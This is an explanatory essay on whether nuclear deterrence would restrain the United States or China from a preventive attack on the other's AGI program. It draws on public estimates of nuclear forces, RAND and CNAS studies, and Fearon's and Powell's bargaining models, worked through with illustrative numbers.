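# Does nuclear deterrence prevent preventive war over AI?

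## Second-strike forces, preventive war and the AI race

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging a rival from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates its restraining effect on war between great powers to the late 1950s. Companies in the United States and China, both nuclear-armed states, are now competing to build more capable artificial intelligence. Some analysts expect this competition to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They also expect that the first state to have AGI could gain a very large military lead. If so, a government that sees itself falling behind might consider attacking before the gap opens. Analysts disagree about whether its rival's nuclear weapons would deter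 it, and the disagreement centers on how nuclear forces survive an attack.

### How a second strike works

A second strike is a nuclear attack made in retaliation for an enemy's first strike. A country's ability to launch one depends on how many of its weapons survive. A few dozen missiles that the enemy cannot find may be enough, even though a thousand would not be if the enemy could destroy them all on the ground.

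In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani gave the standard reasoning that striking first is suicidal if two nuclear powers can each hit back hard enough to inflict unacceptable damage. Strategists call this situation mutual vulnerability, and the retaliation a second strike. Unacceptable damage is the level of expected retaliation that deters a government from striking first. Nobody can measure that level in advance, and it may shift with what a government thinks it will lose by waiting.

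One way to protect a missile is to put it in a silo, a reinforced underground shaft. Satellites can see silos, but the concrete shields the missiles, and building many silos forces an attacker to use more warheads, since each silo requires at least one accurate hit. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 400 US missiles in silos around three air bases, plus 50 silos that the Air Force keeps ready for stored missiles. These researchers work at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which publishes the most widely used public estimates of nuclear arsenals. China has also been building silos since 2020. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes 320 new ones in three northern desert fields, roughly three kilometers apart and too far inland for US conventional cruise missiles to reach.

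Silos are easy targets, so a government that relies on them has a reason to adopt launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. The United States and Russia both keep this option. The Pentagon believes that China is moving toward it and estimates that China likely had five early-warning satellites as of early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues are less sure, because the same satellites and exercises would also suit a force that disperses and fires quickly in a crisis without launching on warning. Launch on warning saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it gives leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

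A mobile launcher is a truck that carries and fires a nuclear missile and survives by moving and hiding. Crews can conceal it under netting, under a bridge or in a tunnel, and they seldom leave it in one place for long. Russia and China rely heavily on these trucks. The United States has none. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that this is because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their roads. Kristensen and colleagues judge that, with China's launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles. Their judgment is based on the means attackers have now, and the argument over AI is largely about whether it will stay true.

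Missile submarines are harder to find than any force on land. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so submarines are detected mainly by sound, and modern ones are very quiet. They can stay submerged for months in an ocean of tens of millions of square miles. According to Kristensen and colleagues, eight to ten of the 14 American missile submarines are usually at sea, and four or five of those are on full alert in their patrol areas. China gets much less protection from its six missile submarines. They are noisy by US and Russian standards, and at times only one is on patrol. In a war China would probably keep them in guarded waters near its coast, but their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea.

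Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so they survive by leaving their bases before an attack arrives. Since 2019 American crews have practiced flying to many smaller airfields, some of them in Canada, which increases the number of places an enemy would have to hit. An enemy with enough long-range weapons could still hit several at once. China has about 20 nuclear bombers and one publicly known base for them, where tunnels wide enough for the aircraft run into a mountain. These bombers lack the range to threaten the continental United States.

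### American, Russian and Chinese forces

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the FAS team's running table, puts usable stockpiles at about 3,700 warheads for the United States, 4,400 for Russia and 620 for China. The American and Russian figures each exclude more than 1,000 retired warheads. The team has since updated the table for 2026, and its July 2026 study of China also gives 620. The *New York Times* repeated that figure in November, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Launcher counts for China and Russia come from the team's *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026) and *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

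| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 450 (400 loaded) | 126 | 343 (many still empty) |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Warheads for long-range or nuclear bombers | 300 at bases | 200 at bases | 20 |

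The American figure is the most reliable. FAS researchers had estimated a stockpile of 3,708 warheads, close to the 3,748 that the US government disclosed for September 2023. For Russia, US Strategic Command gave a total of about 4,600 in March 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) treat that as an upper bound in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and estimate 4,400.

The estimate for China is less certain. The Pentagon puts the stockpile in the "low 600s", and the FAS researchers can match that only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon says that China has loaded more than 100 of those silos, but the researchers found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. The yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also gives 620, but this is not an independent estimate because Kristensen and Korda (2026), who worked on the FAS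 estimate, also wrote the yearbook's chapter, *World nuclear forces*.

Roughly 480 of China's 620 warheads are for missiles that could reach at least part of the continental United States, though the 72 on submarines could do so only from certain waters. Of the rest, about 100 are for regional missiles, 20 for bombers and 19 for launchers that have yet to enter service. The Pentagon expects China's total to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but far fewer warheads.

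Russia's and China's nuclear forces differ as much in readiness as in size. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles armed and able to launch within minutes. China stores nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles, so most of its force would be unarmed during a surprise attack in peacetime. Kristensen and colleagues do not think this undermines China's ability to retaliate, because a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension in which crews could fit the warheads. Their argument is weaker for a preventive attack than for most others, because the attacker chooses the timing and has good reason to strike when tension is low.

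Russia belongs in the comparison even though the AI race is mainly between the United States and China. Some writers fear that AGI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting power to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. A state that could disarm China but not Russia would not have that advantage.

### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Lalwani distinguishes three ways to undermine a rival's second strike. A state could destroy the weapons before the rival uses them, cut the networks the rival's leaders use to order a strike, or intercept the missiles in flight.

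Destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons requires counterforce, which means targeting the weapons and their command rather than cities. A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable all of the weapons before they can be fired. Such a strike may fail even if it destroys nearly all of them. The attacker has to locate every submarine at sea and every mobile launcher, and hit them at nearly the same time as the silos and airfields. Winter-Levy argues that even much better submarine tracking is not enough, because a single submarine that escapes can carry enough warheads to make victory meaningless.

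An attack on command systems can stop the order to fire from reaching missiles that are still intact. Nuclear forces depend on sensors that report an attack, a small number of people who may authorize a response, and radio, cable and satellite links to the crews. If those links fail, a submarine with a full load of missiles may never receive the order to fire. States plan for this, so an attacker cannot assume it is safe from retaliation because the capital has stopped communicating.

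Missile defenses intercept missiles that the other side has managed to launch. Existing American defenses are not built to stop a full Chinese attack, but they would have an easier task against the few missiles left after a disarming strike. This is why Chinese and Russian planners worry about defenses that look modest on their own. An attacker could also combine all three methods, so that each could be less effective than it would need to be alone.

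Chinese military researchers commonly fear that AI will help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to Stanciuc's account of a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Such papers are better evidence of what China's military scholars fear than of what its leaders believe, although Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing.

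### Preventive and preemptive war

A preventive war is one a state starts to avoid facing a stronger rival later, even though it could have peace for now. In a preemptive war, the attacker strikes first because it believes war will come within hours or days whatever it does. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example of a preventive strike, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near the border.

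Writing on AI often blurs the distinction between preventive and preemptive war. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, considers a country with AGI that might "preemptively" attack others before they attain it too. Strategists would call this preventive war, since no attack on the country with AGI is imminent. The leading country may want to attack before its lead disappears, and a lagging country may want to attack before that lead becomes overwhelming. In a crisis, a leading country that believes its rival is about to launch a preventive attack has a reason to preempt it.

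### What an attack on an AI program could mean

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the subject into mainstream policy debate with *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes. Stokes advises Washington to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, one alone has it, and both have it. The choices change with each phase, though Stokes warns that the boundaries between phases may blur if nobody can observe when AGI arrives.

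The press focused on the military part of the proposal. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented it as a call to prepare for bombing Chinese data centers. CNAS actually recommends an exercise, alongside measures other than strikes, such as diplomatic channels with China on AGI and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS also doubts two premises of the more alarming scenarios. It finds that AGI is a growing priority for Beijing but not yet the overriding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might not always work.

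"Intervene" covers very different acts. The mildest is cyber sabotage, which means breaking into a rival's systems to corrupt its AI models, spoil their training or damage the computers that run them. Agents on the inside could do similar harm. In the passages Wilkins quotes, Stokes suggests that such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

A government could instead bomb the data centers with conventional weapons. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a forecast that great powers will use cyberattacks or physical strikes to keep rivals from reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. Targets would include the energy infrastructure that supplies the computers. Such bombing would be an open act of war on a nuclear-armed state's territory and would leave that state's nuclear forces in place.

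The most serious act is a disarming nuclear strike on the state that owns the data centers. Its immediate targets would be silos, submarines, launchers and command posts, so that the rival could not retaliate for this or any later attack. CNAS does not mention such a strike in any of its recommendations.

After cyber sabotage or conventional bombing, the victim could still use its nuclear weapons, so the attacker's safety depends on whether the victim would use them to respond to the loss of computers and its place in the AI race. After a disarming strike, the victim would have every motive to retaliate, so the attacker's safety depends on whether enough of the victim's nuclear weapons survived. Evidence that submarines are hard to find is therefore much more relevant to the risks of a disarming strike than to those of a cyberattack.

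### Three views of the danger

On one view, neither the United States nor China can attack the other's AI program, because the risk of nuclear retaliation would outweigh anything the attacker hoped to gain.

A second view is that AGI may let a state defeat its rival's second strike. On this view, a state that expects to lose its deterrent this way has reason to attack while the deterrent still works, because its rival cannot make a binding promise not to exploit the strength it will gain (the commitment problem).

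According to a third, the lagging state could threaten nuclear war unless the leader halts its program. Such a threat is a form of compellence, which aims to make a rival stop or undo something, whereas deterrence aims to keep it from starting.

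## The view that nuclear retaliation makes preventive attack too costly

The expectation that neither the United States nor China will attack the other's AI program comes from an older argument about how nuclear weapons changed the balance of power. Before 1945, a state that let a rival grow much stronger risked invasion and conquest, so it could have good reason to fight while it still had a chance of winning. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that this reason weakens once both sides have a secure second strike. If enough of a state's warheads would survive a first strike to make attacking it not worthwhile, it hardly matters whether its rival has more.

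Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that military superiority had lost much of its political value. Under mutual vulnerability, winning on the battlefield no longer protects a country's people, because the losing side can still destroy the winner's cities. Jervis also concluded that two rivals could both be secure at once, which is hard when security depends on having the larger army.

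Preventive war is more dangerous for a government if its rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Waiting is also less dangerous if the government can retaliate this way itself, because even a much stronger rival could not conquer it without losing cities.

### What a large lead can buy

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, applies this reasoning to AGI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population less than half of South Korea's and 7 percent of America's. Its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, whereas without them it would need a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. The huge American advantage in warheads and conventional forces has not stopped Kim Jong Un from building more nuclear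 weapons. Fearon infers that even a country made vastly richer by AGI could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

On this account, nuclear powers can still go to war, but military strength matters less to the outcome. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size and skill. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the side that cares more about the outcome may prevail over a stronger opponent. Kim, for instance, plausibly cares more about keeping power than the United States cares about removing him.

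Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar case about AI in *Foreign Affairs* and then in their March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They accept that AI may bring very large economic and military advantages, but argue that nuclear deterrence limits what a state can do with them, because pressing a nuclear-armed rival on its territory or the survival of its government risks nuclear escalation. Winter-Levy's example is Russia. The United States has an economy about 15 times larger and far superior conventional forces, yet it has limited leverage over Moscow on the issues Russian leaders care about most.

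Winter-Levy adds that technological superiority does not reliably produce political control. The United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its enemies. It also had a nuclear monopoly for a few years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate it. These cases give only limited reassurance, because the United States could accept defeat in Vietnam and Afghanistan and withdraw, and the Chinese government could not count on an American president with AGI to show the restraint that American leaders showed in the 1940s.

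The limit on coercion protects only a state's most important interests. Fearon expects that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory, sometimes even from a nuclear-armed opponent. China could therefore lose influence and some disputed territory to a United States with AGI while its government and core territory stayed safe. This only slightly weakens the case against preventive war, since few governments would risk nuclear war to avoid such losses. Taiwan is harder to classify, and Fearon lists it among the issues that nuclear powers might care about enough to run serious risks.

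A state with AGI might also look for ways around nuclear weapons, such as economic pressure, propaganda or cyberattacks. Winter-Levy thinks new forms of competition are possible but notes that these tools have a poor record against nuclear-armed states. The United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still cannot make it give way on issues it cares about. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could take control of the minds of a country's leaders. He sees no obvious defense against this, but thinks the country would probably then have bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

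### Whether AGI would bring lasting dominance

This view would fail if AGI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a strict definition from a forthcoming paper by Coates, under which a state has such an advantage only if it can sustain its dominance indefinitely. To do so, it would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it finds acceptable. That requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and Coates concludes that a state with sole possession of powerful AI would probably not meet them.

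The number of conditions matters because each one can add a chance of failure. If an attacker must succeed at five tasks and has a 90 percent chance at each, its chance of succeeding at all five is only 59 percent, assuming the tasks are independent. But they may not be, because an AI that is very good at finding submarines may also be very good at finding trucks. Multiplying the chances can therefore make dominance look less likely than it is.

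Coates's conclusion is also less reassuring because the definition of a decisive strategic advantage excludes any lead that a state could not sustain indefinitely. A two-year lead would not qualify, but it might be long enough to disarm a rival or bring down its government. A Chinese planner could accept everything Coates concludes and still fear a temporary American advantage.

Fearon mainly argues that even if an AGI could plan a successful disarming strike, its owners would have no good way to know that the plan would work. A disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse against the real target. Fearon also expects a threatened state to respond with decoys, better-protected communications and other ways of delivering warheads. Later sections cover the evidence on submarines, mobile launchers, missile defense and command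 systems.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone can make such forecasts. They write that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If that is right, Fearon's obstacles are weaker evidence than they seem, but people who predict that deterrence will fail are also guessing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that states could be dangerously vulnerable for a time if AI improves faster than they can adapt their forces, and want governments to prepare for this even if it seems improbable.

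### The RAND study of preventive war

Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, address preventive war over AI most directly. They leave the technical forecasts to others and consider the political question of whether states would go to war over AGI if it arrives and is as important as its promoters expect. Their study first appeared in May 2025 as *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) and later as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

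The RAND researchers identify four variables that affect the answer, which the newsletter Import AI quotes:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the different preventive strategies would be
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

A state is under the most pressure to attack when it expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival and believes force would prevent the shift without unacceptable losses. The researchers think AGI is most likely to prompt a preventive attack if leaders expect it to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come quickly and the first state to keep its lead.

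After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place this estimate near the low end of published opinion. No state has AGI yet, so no government has faced this decision, and the estimate depends on how well the scenarios capture what leaders would believe and want.

The RAND researchers also find that states are more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Uncertainty may be part of the explanation. A government that wants to prevent a monopoly has to start a war based on a forecast, which may be wrong about what AGI can do or who will get it. A government that already has AGI knows much more about its value, and may also be better able to attack and to defend itself.

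A lagging state may also have options other than attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, learn from American work through espionage, and then try to use the technology better. An attack would then destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control and use an AGI built by a private company.

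Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that an attack might not eliminate the rival's program. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. However, the argument about science fiction is becoming weaker. They quote President Donald Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins, and a leader who believes this will not see a rival's data centers as harmless.

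### A break-even test

A short inequality shows how these considerations fit together. A preventive attack pays, on average, only if

s × q × L > r × N + K

The left side is what the attacker gains by attacking. q is the chance that the rival's AGI will lead to domination if nobody interferes, s is the share of that chance the attack removes, and L is the attacker's loss if the rival dominates. The right side is what the attacker loses by attacking. The attack raises the chance of nuclear war by r, N is the loss from nuclear war, and K is all other losses, such as those from conventional fighting and reduced trade.

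Suppose that an attack would halve the danger (s = 0.5), that the rival's AGI has a one-in-five chance of bringing domination (q = 0.2), that domination would be half as bad as nuclear war (L = N/2), and that there are no other downsides (K = 0). The left side is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5N, or 0.05N. The attack is worthwhile only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. These numbers and those in the table below are illustrative, not estimates. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

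| Assumption | Attack pays only if r is below |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 5% |
| The attack removes a tenth of the danger (s = 0.1) | 1% |
| Domination is very unlikely (q = 0.02) | 0.5% |
| Domination is likely (q = 0.8) | 20% |
| Domination is as bad as nuclear war (L = N) | 10% |
| Other costs equal 3% of the loss from nuclear war (K = 0.03N) | 2% |

If the other costs reach 5 percent of the loss from nuclear war, the attack does not pay even with no added nuclear risk.

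The most uncertain of these quantities is probably q. Patell and Guest list three things that a U.S. rival might doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival. If each has a 60 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, q is about 22 percent, close to the starting value. At 90 percent each, q is 73 percent and the break-even risk is about 18 percent. So people who disagree only moderately about each step can disagree a great deal about whether to attack.

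The value of s depends on what the attack accomplishes. If the rival can rebuild its data centers in a year, or has copied its models elsewhere, the attack may only postpone the danger. It could also make the danger worse, because the rival would have more reason to use AGI against the attacker once it recovered. A state with a small chance of permanently destroying the program would need to be very confident before attacking that the war would stay conventional.

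The size of L depends on whose loss it is. Delaney considers the premise that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party loses power entirely or China stops being a great power. Either outcome would be much less terrible than nuclear war for most Chinese people, but losing power might be nearly as bad as nuclear war for the leaders who would order an attack, which would put their L closer to N. Delaney also stresses that the danger would come from the gap in capabilities, not the date one side crosses a threshold. If China stayed close behind, both q and L would be smaller.

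Of the RAND variables, the expected power shift determines q and L in the inequality, the effectiveness of the attack is s, and the cost of the attack appears in r, N and K. The belief that conflict is inevitable affects r, which counts only the *added* chance of nuclear war. A government that expects to fight its rival sooner or later will think that attacking now adds little to that chance. It might even believe that an early attack reduces it, in which case r would be negative and deterrence would no longer restrain the government.

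Real leaders may not compare averages in this way. Winter-Levy observes that governments know what a nuclear war would look like but find it much harder to picture life after a rival has won the AGI race. That could make leaders refuse to attack even when the inequality favors it. The inequality also leaves out the value of waiting. A government that holds off for six months may learn whether the rival's AGI is as dangerous as it feared, but waiting loses this value if the government thinks it will be too late to act by then.

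### Suicidal attacks and bad bets

Supporters of this view sometimes describe an attack on a nuclear power as suicidal and sometimes as not worth the risk, which are different claims. An attack is suicidal if nuclear retaliation is practically certain, so that r is close to 1. Since s and q are at most 1, such an attack makes sense only if leaders consider domination by their rival worse than nuclear war. This holds even if they are wildly wrong about AGI or convinced that the rival is months from ruling the world.

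An attack is expected to do more harm than good if it raises the risk of nuclear war by more than the break-even level, even if war is far from certain. Suppose an attack adds 8 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. With the starting values, that is above the break-even level, so a government that calculates this way will not attack. A government that thinks domination is twice as likely (q = 0.4) has a break-even level of 10 percentage points, so it will attack, and the attack will probably not cause a nuclear war. This kind of deterrence can therefore fail if an intelligence report or a change of leader raises the government's estimate of q.

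Lalwani's argument that striking first would be suicidal concerns a nuclear first strike. Cyber sabotage and the bombing of data centers may instead be bad bets, depending largely on how likely they are to escalate. RAND's finding that preventive war is improbable is also consistent with some attacks being bad bets rather than suicidal.

Even a nuclear first strike is suicidal only while the second strike is secure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for such a strike. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, V the value of success, D the damage from nuclear war if it fails, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which means that success must be worth at least

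V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is zero and the strike has an even chance of success, success must be worth as much as avoiding nuclear war. At a 90 percent chance, it needs to be worth only a ninth as much, and at 99 percent, about a hundredth. Greater damage from nuclear war raises the threshold, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. But a large increase in the chance of success can offset even enormous damage.

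The same paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, where it assumes that the first state to get AGI would dominate the other completely, nuclear weapons included. The loser would then have no credible second strike, and the expected damage from a catastrophe would have no effect on when a state chooses to deploy AGI. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani reject the assumption of complete dominance. If they are right, the loser keeps its ability to retaliate and the ordinary nuclear formula still applies.

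Leaders who would never have accepted a certain nuclear war have sometimes accepted the risk of one. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States ran that risk to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it had clear evidence that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

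## The view that expected AI weapons revive the motive to attack first

The case against preventive war depends on the rival's second strike still working when war comes, and some writers on AI expect that it will not. A government that agrees with them could consider attacking without being reckless or misinformed, because it would be weighing a dangerous war now against a future in which it can no longer defend itself.

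### How AI might disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of the technical claim in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very suddenly.

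Aschenbrenner believes this advantage would extend to nuclear forces. Better sensors could locate mobile launchers and the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones could enter the rival's territory and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He concludes that the leading state could destroy its rival's military power without significant casualties.

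The Gulf War is much better evidence about conventional war than about nuclear war. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could make mistakes without risking nuclear retaliation. It lost 31 tanks and still won easily, but 31 surviving nuclear missiles would be a catastrophe for an attacker. Aschenbrenner also offers no engineering analysis of the sensors and drones.

The Foundation for American Innovation's argument relies on cheaper hardware instead of superintelligence. It considers a successful counterforce strike nearly impossible today, but estimates that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leading state could then buy about ten times as many sensors, missiles and interceptors for the same money, while its rival paid the old price for countermeasures. The danger comes from this gap, because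 if costs fell equally for both states, the defender could also afford many more decoys and launchers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in other ways, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would end nuclear deterrence and leave the rivals at that state's mercy. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's power grid would give only subnuclear dominance, whereas a way to locate every submarine in the ocean could contribute to a strategic monopoly. Many predictions about AI weapons, including most of those about drones, concern subnuclear dominance and have little bearing on whether a country could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

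In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are unsure whether Aschenbrenner is right. They point out that nuclear weapons are old, simple technology and are not networked, and that physics limits how well the sound of a submarine's engine carries through churning seawater. But they allow that AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

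They also argue that AGI could be dangerous even if it never disarms anyone. A state that feared for its deterrent might authorize more people to launch nuclear weapons, or build a "dead hand" system, which fires automatically unless someone regularly stops it. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile where it is stored, causing a nuclear winter that would harm its attacker without any missile having to reach it. All of these measures increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear attack, and a state might adopt them even if the weapon it feared did not work.

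Karl Mueller, writing about preventive attack in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Fearon's technical objections to a disarming first strike, described above, therefore prevent war only if the government that feels threatened accepts them. Chinese military planners who cannot rule out an American breakthrough may not find them reassuring.

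### Why a promise would not remove the motive

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is the commitment problem, in which nobody can make a rising state keep to generous terms once it has the power to demand more.

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to break that promise, and Austria would have had to give way. The promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin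 much more willing to risk a war once a crisis had begun, though it did not cause the First World War by itself.

Fear of AGI might likewise make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, rather than start a war when there is no crisis. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

Neither state in Fearon's model misunderstands the other, so better intelligence about each other would not solve the problem. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that superintelligence makes the problem especially severe. Countries normally keep treaties partly because they would lose trade and allies by breaking them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have to worry about those losses. China might happily accept American superintelligence if the United States could guarantee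 to share the wealth and leave China alone, but it is hard to see what would make the guarantee binding. Delaney suggests that the United States could prohibit its AI from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. He doubts that Washington would agree to limit itself so much.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power must be. Two states are dividing something of total value B. M₁ is what the rising state could secure by fighting and M₂ is what the declining state could secure, both at time t. War follows if

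δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the growth in what the rising state could get by fighting, where δ is the weight both states give to the future. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as war would give it. When this growth is larger than the surplus, the rising state cannot credibly promise its rival enough to make peace worthwhile.

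Powell's result applies to shifts in power that are both large and rapid. If power shifts slowly, the rising state has more time to compensate its rival before it is strong enough to break any deal between them. A shift that takes until the mid-2030s is therefore less dangerous in this respect than one that takes a few months.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China are disputing a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. AI is about to make the United States stronger, so China is the lagging state. Assume both governments care about the future as much as the present, and the shift will come too soon for concessions made beforehand to matter. All figures are illustrative.

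Suppose the United States and China are dividing something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would do each side damage worth 10. Each can then expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting now, so peace leaves a surplus of 20 to divide. Now suppose AI will raise the United States' chance of winning to 80 percent, which increases what it can expect from fighting by 30, from 40 to 70. It will then accept no less than 70, so China can hope for at most 30. China can expect 40 from fighting now, so it attacks. If the shift were only 15, the United States would insist on 55, and China could still hope for 45 without a war, which is more than the 40 it expects from fighting.

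If each side would lose 45 in a war, each can expect 5 from fighting, and the surplus is 90. Even if AI made an American victory certain, the United States would get only 55 by fighting, a shift of 50. For the shift to exceed 90, AI would also have to cut American losses from 45 to less than 5, preventing nearly all the damage China can now inflict. If AI cut those losses only to 20, the United States would insist on 80, but China could still get the remaining 20, more than the 5 it can expect from fighting now.

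If war does 100 in damage to each side, fighting is worth −50. China would be better off giving up the entire prize, which leaves it with 0, unless it expects to be destroyed anyway. Suppose that if China were destroyed, it would lose the prize and suffer another 100 in damage, for a total of −100. Fighting now is then the better choice if China thinks the chance of destruction is more than one half.

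| Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Surplus from peace | What leads the lagging state to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20 | A shift of more than 20 |
| 45 | 5 | 90 | A shift of more than 90, which requires certain victory for the rival at a cost below 5 |
| 100 | −50 | 200 | A better than even chance of being destroyed anyway |

Secure second-strike forces keep the United States and China out of the first row. A larger economy or better drones would improve America's chance of winning, but that alone cannot cause a war in the second row. The ability to disarm China would both improve America's chances and remove most of the losses it would suffer in a war. The argument therefore depends heavily on submarines, mobile launchers and missile defense. Fearon developed the theory of preventive war but doubts that AGI will lead to one, because he does not expect AGI to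 let a country fight a nuclear power with almost no losses.

Beyond Powell's threshold, no promise that the rising state could keep would be enough to prevent war. War can start below that threshold if the rising state takes everything it can get. Fearon's version assumes that it does, and patient states then fight over much smaller shifts in power. If China expected to be left with nothing, it would gain 5 by fighting now, even in the second row. That is a small gain for such a destructive war, but it means that peace depends partly on the stronger state leaving its rival something to lose.

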